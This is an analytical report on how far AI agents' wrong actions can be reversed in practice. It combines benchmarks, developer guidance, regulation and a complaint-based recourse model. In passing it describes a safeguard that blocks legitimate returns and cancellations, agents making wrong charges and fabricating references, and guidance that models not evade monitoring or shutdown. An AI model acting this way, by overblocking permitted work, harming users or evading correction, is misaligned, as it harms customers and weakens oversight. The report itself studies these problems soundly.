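The paper tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Six models each made 150 runs in each setting. POLAR increased the average reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on the airline tasks. The average reward for gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the retail tasks.

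The reward measures whether the agent completed the customer's task, not how much harm the safeguard prevented. The paper has no independent labels showing which of the 1,745 blocked decisions would have caused harm. Some or all of the gain may also come from refusing changes in general. In a separate test with one model on the airline tasks, a version of POLAR that recognised only exact inverses gained 0.087 points, and the full system gained 0.080. The curator had listed no exact inverses for the airline, so the restricted version refused almost every change.

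In the shop, POLAR most often blocked the tools for returning or exchanging delivered items and cancelling pending orders, because the curator had declared that these tools had external side effects. But a customer who received the wrong item needs a return or an exchange. That remedy may itself be hard to reverse, and a safeguard that scores only reversibility cannot distinguish a harmful action from the action that corrects it.

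The threshold also affects some settings much more than others. In a separate set of 996 logged decisions, every airline decision had at least one undo sequence scoring 0.50 or more, but only 37% had one scoring 0.80 or more. Every shop decision met both thresholds. The paper didn't test which threshold would prevent the most harm, which would probably depend on who bears the losses in each setting.

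### When the user changes their mind

*Revisable by Design* sorts actions into four classes: idempotent, which here means they change nothing in the outside world; reversible, which means they have an exact inverse; compensable; and irreversible. It aims to help an agent adapt when its own user revises the task partway through. The user notices the problem and tells the agent, which then undoes the action.

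Under this definition, compensation succeeds if it leaves the world acceptable under the user's new instructions. Cancelling a booked ticket for a fee is one example. If the ticket were for a friend, the friend's view would matter only if the user included it in the instructions.

The paper lists a settled financial transaction as irreversible. The same transaction could be R2 under Reversibility Classes if a refund at a limited cost were acceptable, and POLAR could give it a high score if the curator entered a refund tool. All three labels could be reasonable, because they measure different things.

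### The 0.8% estimate

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates how often agents take irreversible actions in real use. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. Claude classified each call using context such as the preceding instructions and conversation. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example.

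That percentage depends heavily on what the other calls did. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files many times during one task. Anthropic notes that sampling individual calls gives extra weight to this kind of work. If nine out of ten calls changed nothing outside the agent, irreversible actions would make up 8% of the calls that did change something. The draft labels in *Can You Undo It?* classify 21% of tools as irreversible, but that figure counts each tool once, however often agents use it.

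Claude judged the calls one at a time, so Anthropic could not see how several actions combined. An agent might copy a customer's details, change the account and delete the old record in three separate calls, each of which looks reversible alone. Anthropic also could not tell whether an action happened in a live system or a test. Privacy rules prevented its staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, but they checked the classifications against internal data where possible.

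Even a perfectly accurate classification of single calls could not show whether the people affected get errors corrected. That would require tracing each wrong action to the person it affected and finding out whether they noticed, objected and recovered their loss. A wrong $200 charge could be counted in the 99.2% just because a refund was possible. The 0.8% could include an accurate email that no one would want to take back, so it is not an estimate of harm either.

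Anthropic also found that 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way. It treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified involvement where there was none. The human involved may be an employee who approves a charge that a customer, who never sees the agent at work, has to dispute.

### What public documents show about recovery

The customer's chance of getting an action corrected also depends on whether the system around the agent lets them object. *When Agents Act Unwatched* examined 63 public documents about agents and related systems to see which controls a reader could identify. Of these documents, 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources, including technical documentation and governance frameworks. Most fields in the table below describe functions of the system, while the last records whether a document made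 effects on third parties visible.

| What the audit looked for | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool mediation (how the agent acts through tools) | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |

The audit treated recovery as not applicable to one document, so that row adds up to 62.

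A document counted as clearly showing recovery only if it described a way to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an effect outside the system. Retrying the task did not count. Contestability required a way for a person to challenge an action and get a review or a remedy, so a feedback form with no documented review was at most partial evidence. The only document that met this standard covered the design of contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

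Thirty documents clearly recognised effects on third parties, but none of the accounts of working agents clearly described how those people could challenge an action. According to the paper, an operator may have a complete technical record while the person affected has no notice, no identifier for the action and no way to get a correction.

The audit shows that an outsider relying on these documents would rarely have enough information to judge an action's practical reversibility. Its counts are not an estimate of how many deployed systems lack recourse. The researchers chose documents with enough detail to examine, and one person did the coding. Some of the papers covered other aspects of agents and had no reason to describe a complaints process. A company may also have an effective refund department that its technical documentation never mentions.

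### Developers' written guidance

AI developers also publish guidance on how their models should behave in cases that no label settles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and priorities Anthropic uses in training its general-access models. They generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but think clear rules make the most sense when mistakes would have very serious consequences.

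Under the version of Claude's constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should weigh how reversible a harm is, among other considerations. It should also be especially cautious before potentially destructive actions, because pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. This guidance does not require a list of tools, so it could cover an action that nobody had classified in advance.

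The constitution distinguishes between principals and third parties. Principals, including operators and users, are the people and organisations whose instructions Claude should give weight to. Third parties do not direct Claude's work, but Claude should still give weight to their interests. The stranger at the gym was a third party. Confirmation from the user would have met the need for a human decision without giving the stranger any say. Protecting the stranger would therefore have depended on how Claude or the user weighed the stranger's interests.

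OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announced a version organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. OpenAI writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that agents should fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

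A model could reasonably interpret these principles as covering practical reversibility. If most customers would overlook a wrong charge, a foreseeable consequence of making it is that they never get their money back. But under these principles, the model still has to estimate how many customers would overlook the charge.

The new Spec also has a section on human oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. Correcting a model does not by itself correct its past actions. An engineer might stop the billing agent from making more wrong charges without refunding any customers. Making errors visible would help those customers only if the information reached them or someone willing to pay them back.

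Both companies acknowledge that their models may not follow the guidance fully. OpenAI states that the models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick notes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also criticises many of the new examples for having answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An action that does harm only if people don't complain may well be one of those cases.

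### International and European criteria

Official assessments consider remedies beyond an agent's own tools. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, base the severity of an impact on its scale, scope and "irremediable character". The UN human rights office explains irremediable character as any limit on the ability to restore people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, their situation before the impact.

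This test starts from the affected party's position. For the wrongly charged customer, an equivalent situation would include repayment of the overdraft fee. Anyone could provide the remedy, including the company, a regulator or a court. However, like formal reversibility, irremediability concerns only whether restoration is possible.

The Guiding Principles treat access to a remedy separately from irremediable character. They state that a complaints process should be known to the people it is meant for and should help those who face barriers to using it. An assessor who considered only irremediable character would miss these criteria and could rate an unclaimed refund as a minor problem.

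The EU AI Act uses reversibility to help decide which uses of AI deserve stricter regulation. Article 7 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission add uses to the list of high-risk systems. The Commission must consider whether an outcome is easily "corrigible or reversible", given the technical solutions available. It may not treat an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible.

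That exclusion prevents some of the worst misclassifications. A regulator can't treat a violation of someone's fundamental rights as easily reversible just because an official can change the database entry afterwards. Purely financial outcomes may fall outside the exclusion, so the technical test matters more for them. A refund button would be evidence that a wrong charge is easy to reverse, even though the money is returned only if someone uses the button.

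Article 7 also requires the Commission to consider other factors that bear on practical reversibility, including how far existing EU law provides effective redress, excluding claims for damages, and whether there is an imbalance of power between the affected people and whoever deploys the system. Considering these factors could lead the Commission to ask whether people actually obtain correction. But the Act doesn't combine them with reversibility into a single estimate, so the assessor decides how much weight to give them.

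### Canada's reversibility levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal government departments' automated systems into four levels by impact. Level I decisions often have brief, reversible impacts. Impacts are likely to be reversible and short-term at Level II, difficult to reverse and ongoing at Level III, and irreversible and perpetual at Level IV.

A department finds the level by completing a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which asks whether the impacts of the decision are reversible. The answers contribute to the score that determines the level. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as having a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. An optimistic answer about reversibility can therefore help a system qualify for less human involvement, which may leave more of the checking to the people its decisions affect.

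The directive separately requires departments to tell people about any recourse they have. This makes a complaint or an appeal more likely, but the impact may be irreversible even when people have recourse.

A department that uses an automated system to assess work permit applications might call a refusal reversible because the applicant can appeal or apply again. These remedies differ because a new application leaves the first refusal in place. The applicant may have to pay another fee and explain the earlier refusal. If the system misread a document the first time, it may misread it again.

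Even a quick approval may come too late. An employer who needed someone in March may have hired another person by June, and a permit issued in June would not bring back the job. Reversing the decision would not reverse its impact, which is the subject of the questionnaire.

The answer also depends on how many people use the remedy. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 100 applicants, 40 of them apply again, and 30 receive a permit six months later. All 100 had a way to reverse the refusal, so the department could honestly call the decision reversible. But 70 would still have no permit, and the other 30 would have lost six months of work.

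## The loss that remains when correction depends on a complaint

A label such as "reversible" or "compensable" describes what could happen after a wrong action. To estimate what will happen, a designer has to ask how many affected people get through each step between the wrong action and its correction. The model below assumes that the action was wrong. How often an agent acts wrongly is a separate estimate.

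### A model of recourse

The model uses six quantities. The values in the last column are invented to show the arithmetic for the wrong $200 charge.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H | The loss that the wrong action causes | $200 |
| n | The chance that the affected party notices | 0.6 |
| c | The chance that she complains, if she has noticed | 0.1 |
| w | The chance that she wins, if she has complained | 0.5 |
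| r | The share of the loss that she gets back, if she has won | 0.9 |
| k | The cost of complaining, including her time, whether she wins or loses | $30 |

Suppose the telephone company's agent wrongly charges 1,000 customers $200 each. Of these, 600 notice, 60 complain and 30 win. Each winner gets back $180, perhaps because the company keeps a $20 processing fee. The company therefore returns $5,400 of the $200,000 it took, or 2.7%. This is the charge's practical reversibility:

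practical reversibility = n·c·w·r = 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.027

The 60 people who complain also spend $30 each on doing so. Adding that cost gives the average residual loss:

residual loss = H(1 − n·c·w·r) + n·c·k = $194.60 + $1.80 = $196.40

Any loss from delay comes on top of this. The average also leaves out large differences between customers. The 940 who never complain lose $200 each, the 30 whose complaints fail lose $230 each, and the 30 whose complaints succeed lose $50 each.

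The same formula can be rearranged to show what complaints contribute:

residual loss = H − n·c·(w·r·H − k)

The bracketed term is the average gain from complaining, which is $90 − $30 = $60 here. Only 6% of customers complain, so recourse saves the average customer $3.60. If the bracketed term is negative, complaining costs people more than it recovers, and encouraging more complaints increases the residual loss.

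### Which step to improve

Doubling any one of the four rates would double practical reversibility, but a rate that is already high can't rise much. The next table shows what happens if the company perfects one step and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Change | Practical reversibility | Residual loss |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.7% | $196.40 |
| Everyone notices (n = 1) | 4.5% | $194.00 |
| Everyone who notices complains (c = 1) | 27% | $164.00 |
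| Every complaint wins (w = 1) | 5.4% | $191.00 |
| Winners get everything back (r = 1) | 3.0% | $195.80 |
| Complaining costs nothing (k = 0) | 2.7% | $194.60 |

The complaint rate is the lowest rate in this example, so it offers the most room for improvement. Even a flawless review process would leave an average loss of $191, because only 60 of the 1,000 customers reach it.

Improvements also reinforce each other. Perfect noticing alone saves the average customer $2.40 and perfect complaining alone saves $32.40, but together they save $56.40.

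In practice, changing one value usually changes others. More people would probably complain if complaining were free, so the last row understates the benefit of lowering k. The row for complaints may overstate the benefit of raising c, because people who now stay silent may have weaker evidence or less time than those who complain.

### When the rates can be multiplied

Multiplying the rates gives an exact result even if the steps are strongly related, because each rate applies only to the people who completed the previous step. The intermediate numbers cancel out: 600/1,000 × 60/600 × 30/60 = 30/1,000. If people's losses differ, each rate has to be a share of dollars instead of people, so n becomes the share of the total loss that somebody notices, and the other rates change in the same way.

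The numbers no longer cancel if the rates come from different groups. Suppose the agent billed half of the 1,000 customers twice for the same month and charged the other half an obscure fee that they didn't owe. Among those billed twice, 450 notice, 50 complain and 29 win. Among those charged the fee, 150 notice, 10 complain and one wins. In total, 600 still notice, 60 complain and 30 win. But an analyst who applied the overall win rate of 50% to the complaints about the fee would expect five wins instead of one.

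Klerman's *Posner and Class Actions* describes a similar problem in a 1995 case brought by people with haemophilia who had contracted HIV from blood products. The manufacturers had won 12 of the 13 individual cases that reached judgment, and the American appeals judge Richard Posner treated this as a sign that the claims were weak. The legal scholar Charles Silver objected that cases that reach judgment are not a random sample. A manufacturer that fears setting a precedent has reason to settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the rest. Lawyers for the patients told Klerman that a number of cases had settled. If a company quietly refunds its most obvious mistakes, its customers' formal appeals could likewise have a low success rate even though it treats customers fairly well.

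Dividing the number of malpractice claims by the number of incident reports would not give the share of injured patients who complain. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* points out that patients or their lawyers make the claims, while health workers file the reports, and that adverse events explain only a minority of claims.

### When a complaint is worth making

For someone who has noticed a wrong, complaining pays on average if

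w·r·H > k

With the values above, H must exceed $30 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9), or about $67. A customer who contests a wrong $50 charge can expect to recover $22.50, at a cost of $30. If all customers reason this way, nobody contests the charge and its practical reversibility is zero.

An agent that wrongly charges 10,000 customers $50 each takes $500,000 in total. Under these assumptions, no customer has a financial reason to object, so in practice the losses are permanent even though every charge is formally reversible.

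Van den Bergh and Visscher, in *The Preventive Function of Collective Actions for Damages in Consumer Law*, use the term "rational apathy" for the decision not to sue when the expected benefit is smaller than the cost. Their examples of losses too small to pursue individually include excessive credit card interest and incorrectly rounded petrol prices. Posner wrote in a 2004 judgment, quoted by Klerman, that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30." The smallest loss worth pursuing can be much higher in court than at a company's refund desk. *Mass Damages in the Netherlands* gives the example of a victim who could recover €300 but may find the lawyers' fees too high. Wardhaugh observes in *Bogeymen, Lunatics and Fanatics* that when many people do not pursue small claims, whoever caused the harm benefits.

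Even people whose losses are above the threshold may wait for someone else to pay for the case that establishes the wrong, which Van den Bergh and Visscher call free-riding. They argue that collective actions can help by spreading the cost. If the 10,000 customers brought a joint claim costing $100,000, each would pay $10, and with the same w and r, any loss above about $22 would be worth contesting. The $50 charge would then be worth pursuing, though somebody would still have to discover the error and organise the claim.

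A person deciding whether to complain also has to guess her chance of winning. For the $200 charge, complaining is worthwhile if that chance exceeds k ÷ (r·H) = $30 ÷ $180, or about 17%. A customer who believes the company rejects nine out of ten complaints won't complain, even though it accepts half of them. She gives up an expected gain of $60, and because she never complains, she doesn't find out that her estimate was wrong.

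Pessimism could explain some of the silence in the example, where 90% of those who notice don't complain. Others may have good reasons not to complain. For someone who would lose $100 in wages by spending an afternoon on the phone, k exceeds the $90 she could expect to recover. But some people will contest a $50 charge on principle. Complaints are likely to become rare at the threshold, but they don't all stop there.

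### Naming, blaming and claiming

The sociology of law offers a more detailed account of why people stay silent. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide the path from an injury to a claim into three steps:

- Naming means recognising that an experience has been harmful.
- Blaming means holding a person or organisation at fault and believing that something could be done about it.
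- Claiming means telling that person or organisation and asking for a remedy.

Their example is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. As long as the workers took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job, none of them sought compensation. To do so, they first had to see their condition as a problem and then hold their employer or the manufacturer responsible.

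In the model, n roughly corresponds to naming, and c combines blaming and claiming, which can be useful to separate. Of the 540 customers who notice the $200 charge without complaining, some may assume that they used too much data on holiday. Felstiner and colleagues draw on psychological research to argue that people who blame themselves are less likely to voice a grievance. A shorter complaint form would do little to help these customers, but a bill that explained the charge might show them that the company made the mistake.

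Felstiner and colleagues argue that most cases drop out in these early steps, before any institution has a record of them. They therefore suspect that lower court fees and similar reforms may increase inequality, by giving more help to people who have already turned an injury into a dispute. Raising w in the billing example has the same limitation, because perfect reviews would produce 30 more winners, all among the 60 people who already complain.

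Kritzer builds on this framework and describes lawsuits as emerging through a series of stages with barriers between them. This resembles the recourse model, which gives each barrier a rate. But Felstiner and colleagues describe the steps as subjective and unstable, and some of their evidence suggests that the rates can change quickly. After a woman described on Chicago television how she had won damages for a police strip search, hundreds of women phoned the station with similar stories. A publicised win can therefore raise the complaint rate, which would make earlier measurements out of date.

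The first step is also hard to measure. *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts*, a critique of this line of research, argues that the three stages are not clearly separate and that many unperceived injuries can't appear in the data. Asking people about an injury may make them aware of it. Felstiner and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the asbestos case, where questions about symptoms could change what the workers noticed.

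The recourse model also differs from Felstiner and colleagues' account in what counts as a wrong. They call an experience injurious if the person dislikes it, while the model needs a standard that doesn't depend on her feelings, such as whether she owed the money. A customer may resent a correct charge or happily pay a wrong one, so the number of grievances can't be used to measure the number of wrong actions.

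### Costly reversibility in economics

Economists who study investment have long treated reversibility as a matter of degree. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), an investment has costly reversibility if a firm can sell equipment only for less than its purchase price. A firm that pays $50,000 for a van and can resell it for $40,000 can reverse 80% of the purchase.

Kermani and Ma measured this share in *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, using estimates of liquidation values from American bankruptcy filings between 2000 and 2018. In the average industry, selling property, plant and equipment would recover 35% of its net book value, which is the original cost minus depreciation. The figure was above 60% in transportation services and below 10% in personal services. A firm in either industry can formally sell what it bought, but it would recover a much smaller share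 of the book value in personal services.

The economic work also shows that small costs can have large effects on behaviour. If a firm can resell equipment only for less than it paid, it should buy more when the extra revenue would exceed an upper threshold, sell when the revenue falls below a lower one, and otherwise do nothing. *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* finds that even a small gap between the buying and selling prices puts these thresholds closer to their values under complete irreversibility than under free reversal. Complaints also have a range where it is better to do nothing. A $30 cost of complaining makes any loss up to $67 not worth contesting.

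*Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) treats the ability to resell as a put option, a right to sell that the firm can use or ignore. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1996) finds that this option makes a firm more willing to invest. A customer's right to seek a refund is also an option. Once she has noticed the charge, the right is worth w·r·H − k to her, or nothing if that number is negative. On the assumed values, it is worth $60 for the $200 charge and nothing for the $50 charge.

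The analogy fails because the two cases differ in who holds the option to reverse the decision. A firm that buys a van decides on the purchase, bears any loss and chooses when to sell, so a poor resale price gives it a reason to be careful. In the billing case, the company makes the decision, but the customer bears the loss and has to seek the refund. When refunds are hard to get, the company has less reason to be careful, because it keeps an average of $194.60 from each wrong $200 charge. The company can also influence the terms of the refund, since it designs the complaint procedure and judges the result, whereas the owner of a van can at least look for another buyer.

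*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds costs to the planning definition of reversibility. In its example, a shopping agent has placed an order and wants to get back to having the item in its cart. Every step costs 1 unit, except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Before shipping, the agent can cancel, search again and put the item back in the cart for 3 units. After shipping, the same recovery costs at least 12. The worst-case cost has no upper limit, because the item may repeatedly become unavailable before the agent can add it.

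Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent consider asking a human before taking an action whose recovery cost has no acceptable upper bound. Their method does not use probabilities and assumes that the agent can see the current state and undo the action itself, so it has no equivalent of n, c or w.

### Deadlines and delay

In the shopping example, the rise from 3 units to 12 happens when the order ships. Complaints often have a similar cut-off. *When Agents Act Unwatched* lists cancellation windows among the ways to recover from an agent's action and adds that people need time to contest it.

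When complaints have a deadline, n is the chance of noticing the error in time. A customer with a 1% chance of noticing a wrong charge each month has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.99²) of noticing it within a 60-day dispute limit. Extending the limit to six months would raise this to about 6%. A deadline can also reduce c and w, because someone who opens her statement on day 58 has only two days to find her records and write to the company.

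The amount recovered can also shrink over time. Dixit and Pindyck distinguish the gap between buying and selling prices on the day of purchase from how that gap later widens, for example as equipment becomes obsolete. In the recourse model, the equivalent is a share restored, r, that falls as the complaint takes longer.

Suppose an agent wrongly suspends an online seller's account for 30 days, and the seller loses $10 of profit a day, or $300 in total. If the marketplace restores the account after 20 days but doesn't compensate the seller for lost sales, the complaint saves $100 and r is one third. If the marketplace upholds the complaint on day 31, r is zero, even though the marketplace records the appeal as successful.

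Slow reviews can also discourage people from complaining. With w at 0.5 and k at $30, the seller's complaint pays only if a win would save more than $60, so the marketplace would have to decide before day 24. A seller who expects a decision in four weeks has no financial reason to complain.

Some harms keep growing after the action is over. Suppose the $200 charge overdraws each customer's bank account and costs her $3 a week in interest. The company takes ten weeks to answer complaints, and by then all the customers have paid off their overdrafts themselves. If the company never repays the interest, the delay adds $30 per customer and the residual loss rises to $226.40, more than the original charge. An estimate should count such losses only once. In the suspended-account example, H already includes all 30 days of lost profit and the delay lowers r, so a separate delay term would count the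 same days twice.

Waiting may also change what people ask for. Felstiner and colleagues observe that victims of job discrimination often want the job or promotion at first but later become willing to settle for money. They also note that an opponent's foot-dragging can turn a useful procedure into "pointless frustration". A small payment after two years may be recorded as a win, even though the affected party accepted compensation because restoration took too long.

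Delays are likely to be worst when an agent makes the same mistake many times. Dixit and Pindyck point out that a steel manufacturer will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when nobody else will pay much for it. Similarly, a billing agent that overcharges 50,000 customers in one night could overwhelm a complaints office that normally handles a few hundred cases a week. Using values of w and r from an ordinary week would then overestimate how much those customers recover.

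## How often people notice a wrong and complain

The recourse model needs realistic values for n, the chance of noticing a wrong action, and c, the chance of then complaining. Surveys, company records and a large experiment provide evidence about c, but there is much less evidence about n because people can't report a wrong they haven't noticed.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents from two public repositories of harms and controversies involving AI, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They retrieved 979 records by searching for the names of 98 agent products, an "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then removed 29 duplicates and 255 incidents that did not involve a real agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted the rest into 12 kinds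 of failure, and an incident could count under more than one.

Of the incidents, 152 (22%) were classed as failures that went undetected and 42 (6%) as having no effective repair. An error counted as undetected if nobody noticed it before it affected later actions or other people. For example, Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing invented references, which an academic outside the firm found after publication. Lovable's coding agent wrote a faulty access check that ended up in more than 170 applications, one of which exposed 18,697 user records. Somebody must eventually have noticed all 152 errors, because the incident repositories have a record of them.

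Coders classed an incident as having no effective repair if the people affected could not undo the action, correct the result or get a meaningful remedy. In one such incident, Microsoft's Copilot falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the claims returned three days after they were removed. The other 653 incidents may not all have been repaired, because coders could assign this category only if a source report described the failure to put things right, and many news stories end before that point.

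Neither percentage can be used as a rate for agents in general. Estimating how often agents' mistakes go unnoticed requires knowing how many mistakes they make, and the repositories contain only those that became public. Wang and colleagues say their counts cover only reported failures and don't measure how common each failure is in deployment.

The repositories also don't list every public incident. The researchers found 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one repository and 16 in the other, and only six were in both. They also checked 280 of the records their search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents. A wrong $200 charge on one customer's phone bill would probably never enter either repository, even if she noticed it.

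Consumer surveys have a similar gap. CTSI, the professional body for trading standards officers in Britain, warns that the UK's main survey of consumer problems covers only those that people are aware of, and so probably underestimates the total by a wide margin. To measure directly how often people notice errors (n), someone other than the affected party would have to check a sample of transactions and then ask the people concerned whether they had noticed the errors found. Most published complaint rates are instead based on people who already know something went wrong.

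### Acting on a recognised problem

*Consumer Detriment Survey 2024* (Addario, Beardsworth and colleagues, 2025) covers problems UK consumers had with things they had bought or used in the 12 months to April or May 2024. A problem counted if it caused stress, cost money or took up time. Consumers took some action in 78% of the incidents, compared with 82% in the 2021 survey, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

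Even leaving an online review or asking a friend for help counted as "action". Consumers contacted the seller in 75% of the incidents in which they acted, or about 59% of all incidents. They used an ombudsman or another dispute resolution service in 5% of the incidents in which they acted, and took legal action in 1%.

KFF (2023), an American health policy research organisation, found a similar pattern in a survey of 3,605 adults with health insurance. In the past year, 58% had experienced a problem with their insurance, such as a refused claim or a doctor with no available appointments. As in the UK survey, 78% of those who had a problem did something about it. But only 53% of them contacted their insurer, and one in ten filed a formal appeal.

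The right value of c therefore depends on what it takes to get the action reversed. If a phone call to the company is enough, 50% or 60% may be reasonable for people who recognise a problem. If a formal appeal is required, 10% is closer, although some of the problems in KFF's survey, such as a lack of available appointments, were not decisions that anyone could appeal.

People also give up partway. KFF counted 31% of those with a problem as having given up on resolving it, including the 22% who had taken no action. In the recourse model, the analyst can count someone who phones once and then gives up either as not having complained or as having complained and lost, as long as that person is counted only once.

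*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* found that 30% of fraud victims complained to a seller or manufacturer, about 12% to a bank, card company or other payment provider, and fewer than 3% to a government body. Of the people who paid for something they never received, 58% complained to somebody, compared with fewer than 20% of those who bought fraudulent credit card insurance or a fraudulent computer repair. One likely reason is that a missing parcel is easier to recognise than a worthless insurance policy. An unfamiliar charge on a phone bill is probably also hard to recognise as a wrong.

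### Knowing that a remedy exists

People can notice a loss without knowing that they can claim compensation for it. Train delays in Great Britain are a useful example because passengers almost always notice them and the compensation rules are fairly simple. Under a scheme called Delay Repay, most train companies compensate passengers who arrive at least 15 minutes late. Passengers can claim whether the train company or the track owner caused the delay, so they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault.

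The Department for Transport's *Rail Delays and Compensation 2025* (2025) surveyed 4,775 passengers who had experienced an eligible delay in the previous six months. It asked what they had done about the most recent one.

| Response to the delay | Share of eligible passengers |
|---|---|
| Received compensation automatically | 8% |
| Claimed compensation | 37% |
| Did not think about claiming | 24% |
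| Did not think they could claim | 23% |
| Knew they could claim but chose not to | 8% |

The official claim rate of 45% combines the first two rows. Of the 92% of passengers who were not paid automatically, 40% claimed. This 40% is an estimate of c for people who have noticed their loss and have to act to recover it.

About 49% of the group realised that they could claim (45 ÷ 92), and about 82% of those people did so (37 ÷ 45). Far more passengers missed out because they did not realise they could claim than because they decided not to. Slow decisions were not much of an obstacle, since 98% of claimants who had to submit or confirm a claim reported getting an answer within four weeks.

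The split is approximate. Some passengers who "didn't even think about it" may have known about the scheme and forgotten. The respondents also came from online survey panels, so they are used to web forms and may find it easier than most people to fill one in for a train company.

Claim rates can change quickly. *Rail delays and compensation* (2016), a report by the passenger watchdog Transport Focus, found that 12% of eligible passengers claimed in 2013 and 35% in 2016. The rate reached 47% in the Department for Transport's *Rail Delays and Compensation 2023* (2023). It fell to 45% in 2025, the first drop since 2016, according to Transport Focus' *Transport User Voice March 2026* (2026). A designer who used the 2013 figure in 2023 would have underestimated the claim rate by a factor of about four.

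Health insurance rights are less widely understood. The law entitles insured adults to an outside review, by a government agency or an independent medical expert, when an insurer refuses to pay for care they think they need. In a KFF survey of insured adults, only 40% knew this, 9% believed they had no such right, and 51% were unsure. About three quarters did not know which government agency to contact for help with their insurance.

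KFF's 60% figure for people who don't know how to appeal covers insured people in general, many of whom had never needed to find out. It therefore doesn't show that 60% of people whose claims are refused are unable to appeal for that reason. A refusal letter that explains the right to appeal could inform people when they need it, provided they read the explanation.

### A trial of redress letters

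*Encouraging consumers to claim redress* (Adams and Hunt, 2013) describes an experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) on how much difference a letter can make. The FCA worked with a financial firm that was writing voluntarily to almost 200,000 former customers about failings in how it had sold them a product. All of them had cancelled the product within six months of starting to pay for it. The letter asked anyone who felt misled to phone a helpline, and the firm refunded every customer who said they had been misled, so w in the recourse model was 1. The average sum at stake was £21.

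Adams and Hunt varied seven features of the mailing independently. For the envelope and five features of the letter, a random half of the customers received a new version and the other half received the firm's own. They also randomly chose about 20,000 customers to receive a reminder three to six weeks later if they had not yet responded. They balanced the groups by characteristics such as age, gender, type of product and sum owed. Any sizeable difference in response therefore had to come from the mailing.

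An estimated 1.5% of customers claimed a refund when they received the firm's original letter and no reminder. The next table shows how much each change added to that rate when made alone.

| Change to the mailing | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More prominent bullet points at the top of the letter | +4.1 |
| Simpler main text, 40% shorter | +2.0 |
| A sentence in bold saying that the claims process takes five minutes | +1.4 |
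| A reminder | +1.4 |
| A plain envelope with a message to act quickly | +0.2 |
| The logo of the financial regulator | No clear effect |
| The chief executive's signature instead of "Customer Team" | −0.3 |

Prominent bullet points and a shorter text together added 1.0 point less than the sum of their separate effects, perhaps because both helped busy readers see quickly what the letter was about. A reminder added 2.3 points more if the letter had prominent bullet points than if it didn't. With all five helpful changes, the estimated response rate was 11.9%, more than seven times the original rate. As a check, Adams and Hunt looked only at customers who received that combination and found a response rate of 11.5%, compared with 1.3% for the original letter.

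The results were hard to predict. The researchers expected the new envelope to have a strong effect, because people can't respond to a letter they haven't opened. But it also left out the firm's logo, which may have offset the benefit of the message. The chief executive's signature reduced responses among women but had no detectable effect on men.

Reminders worked better when they came sooner. Among customers who had not responded after three weeks, each further week of delay lowered the response rate by about half a percentage point. On average, every £1 the firm spent on posting reminders led to £2.33 in extra compensation for customers. The firm paid for both the postage and the compensation, so more effective reminders cost it more. Adams and Hunt note that firms may not have enough incentive to improve such letters on their own.

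The 1.5% figure is unusually low and would be a poor estimate for other settings. Some customers had already received a refund, some were probably happy with the sale, and the firm may have had old addresses for others. Among the firm's current customers, who were not part of the trial, about 20% responded. The size of the change seems more likely to carry over. A company that notifies customers of a billing agent's mistakes could recover several times as much money for them by rewriting the notice, without changing its refund policy.

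### How much the size of the loss matters

If people weigh the expected refund against the trouble of complaining, those with larger losses should complain more often. The evidence for this is fairly weak when the sums are small.

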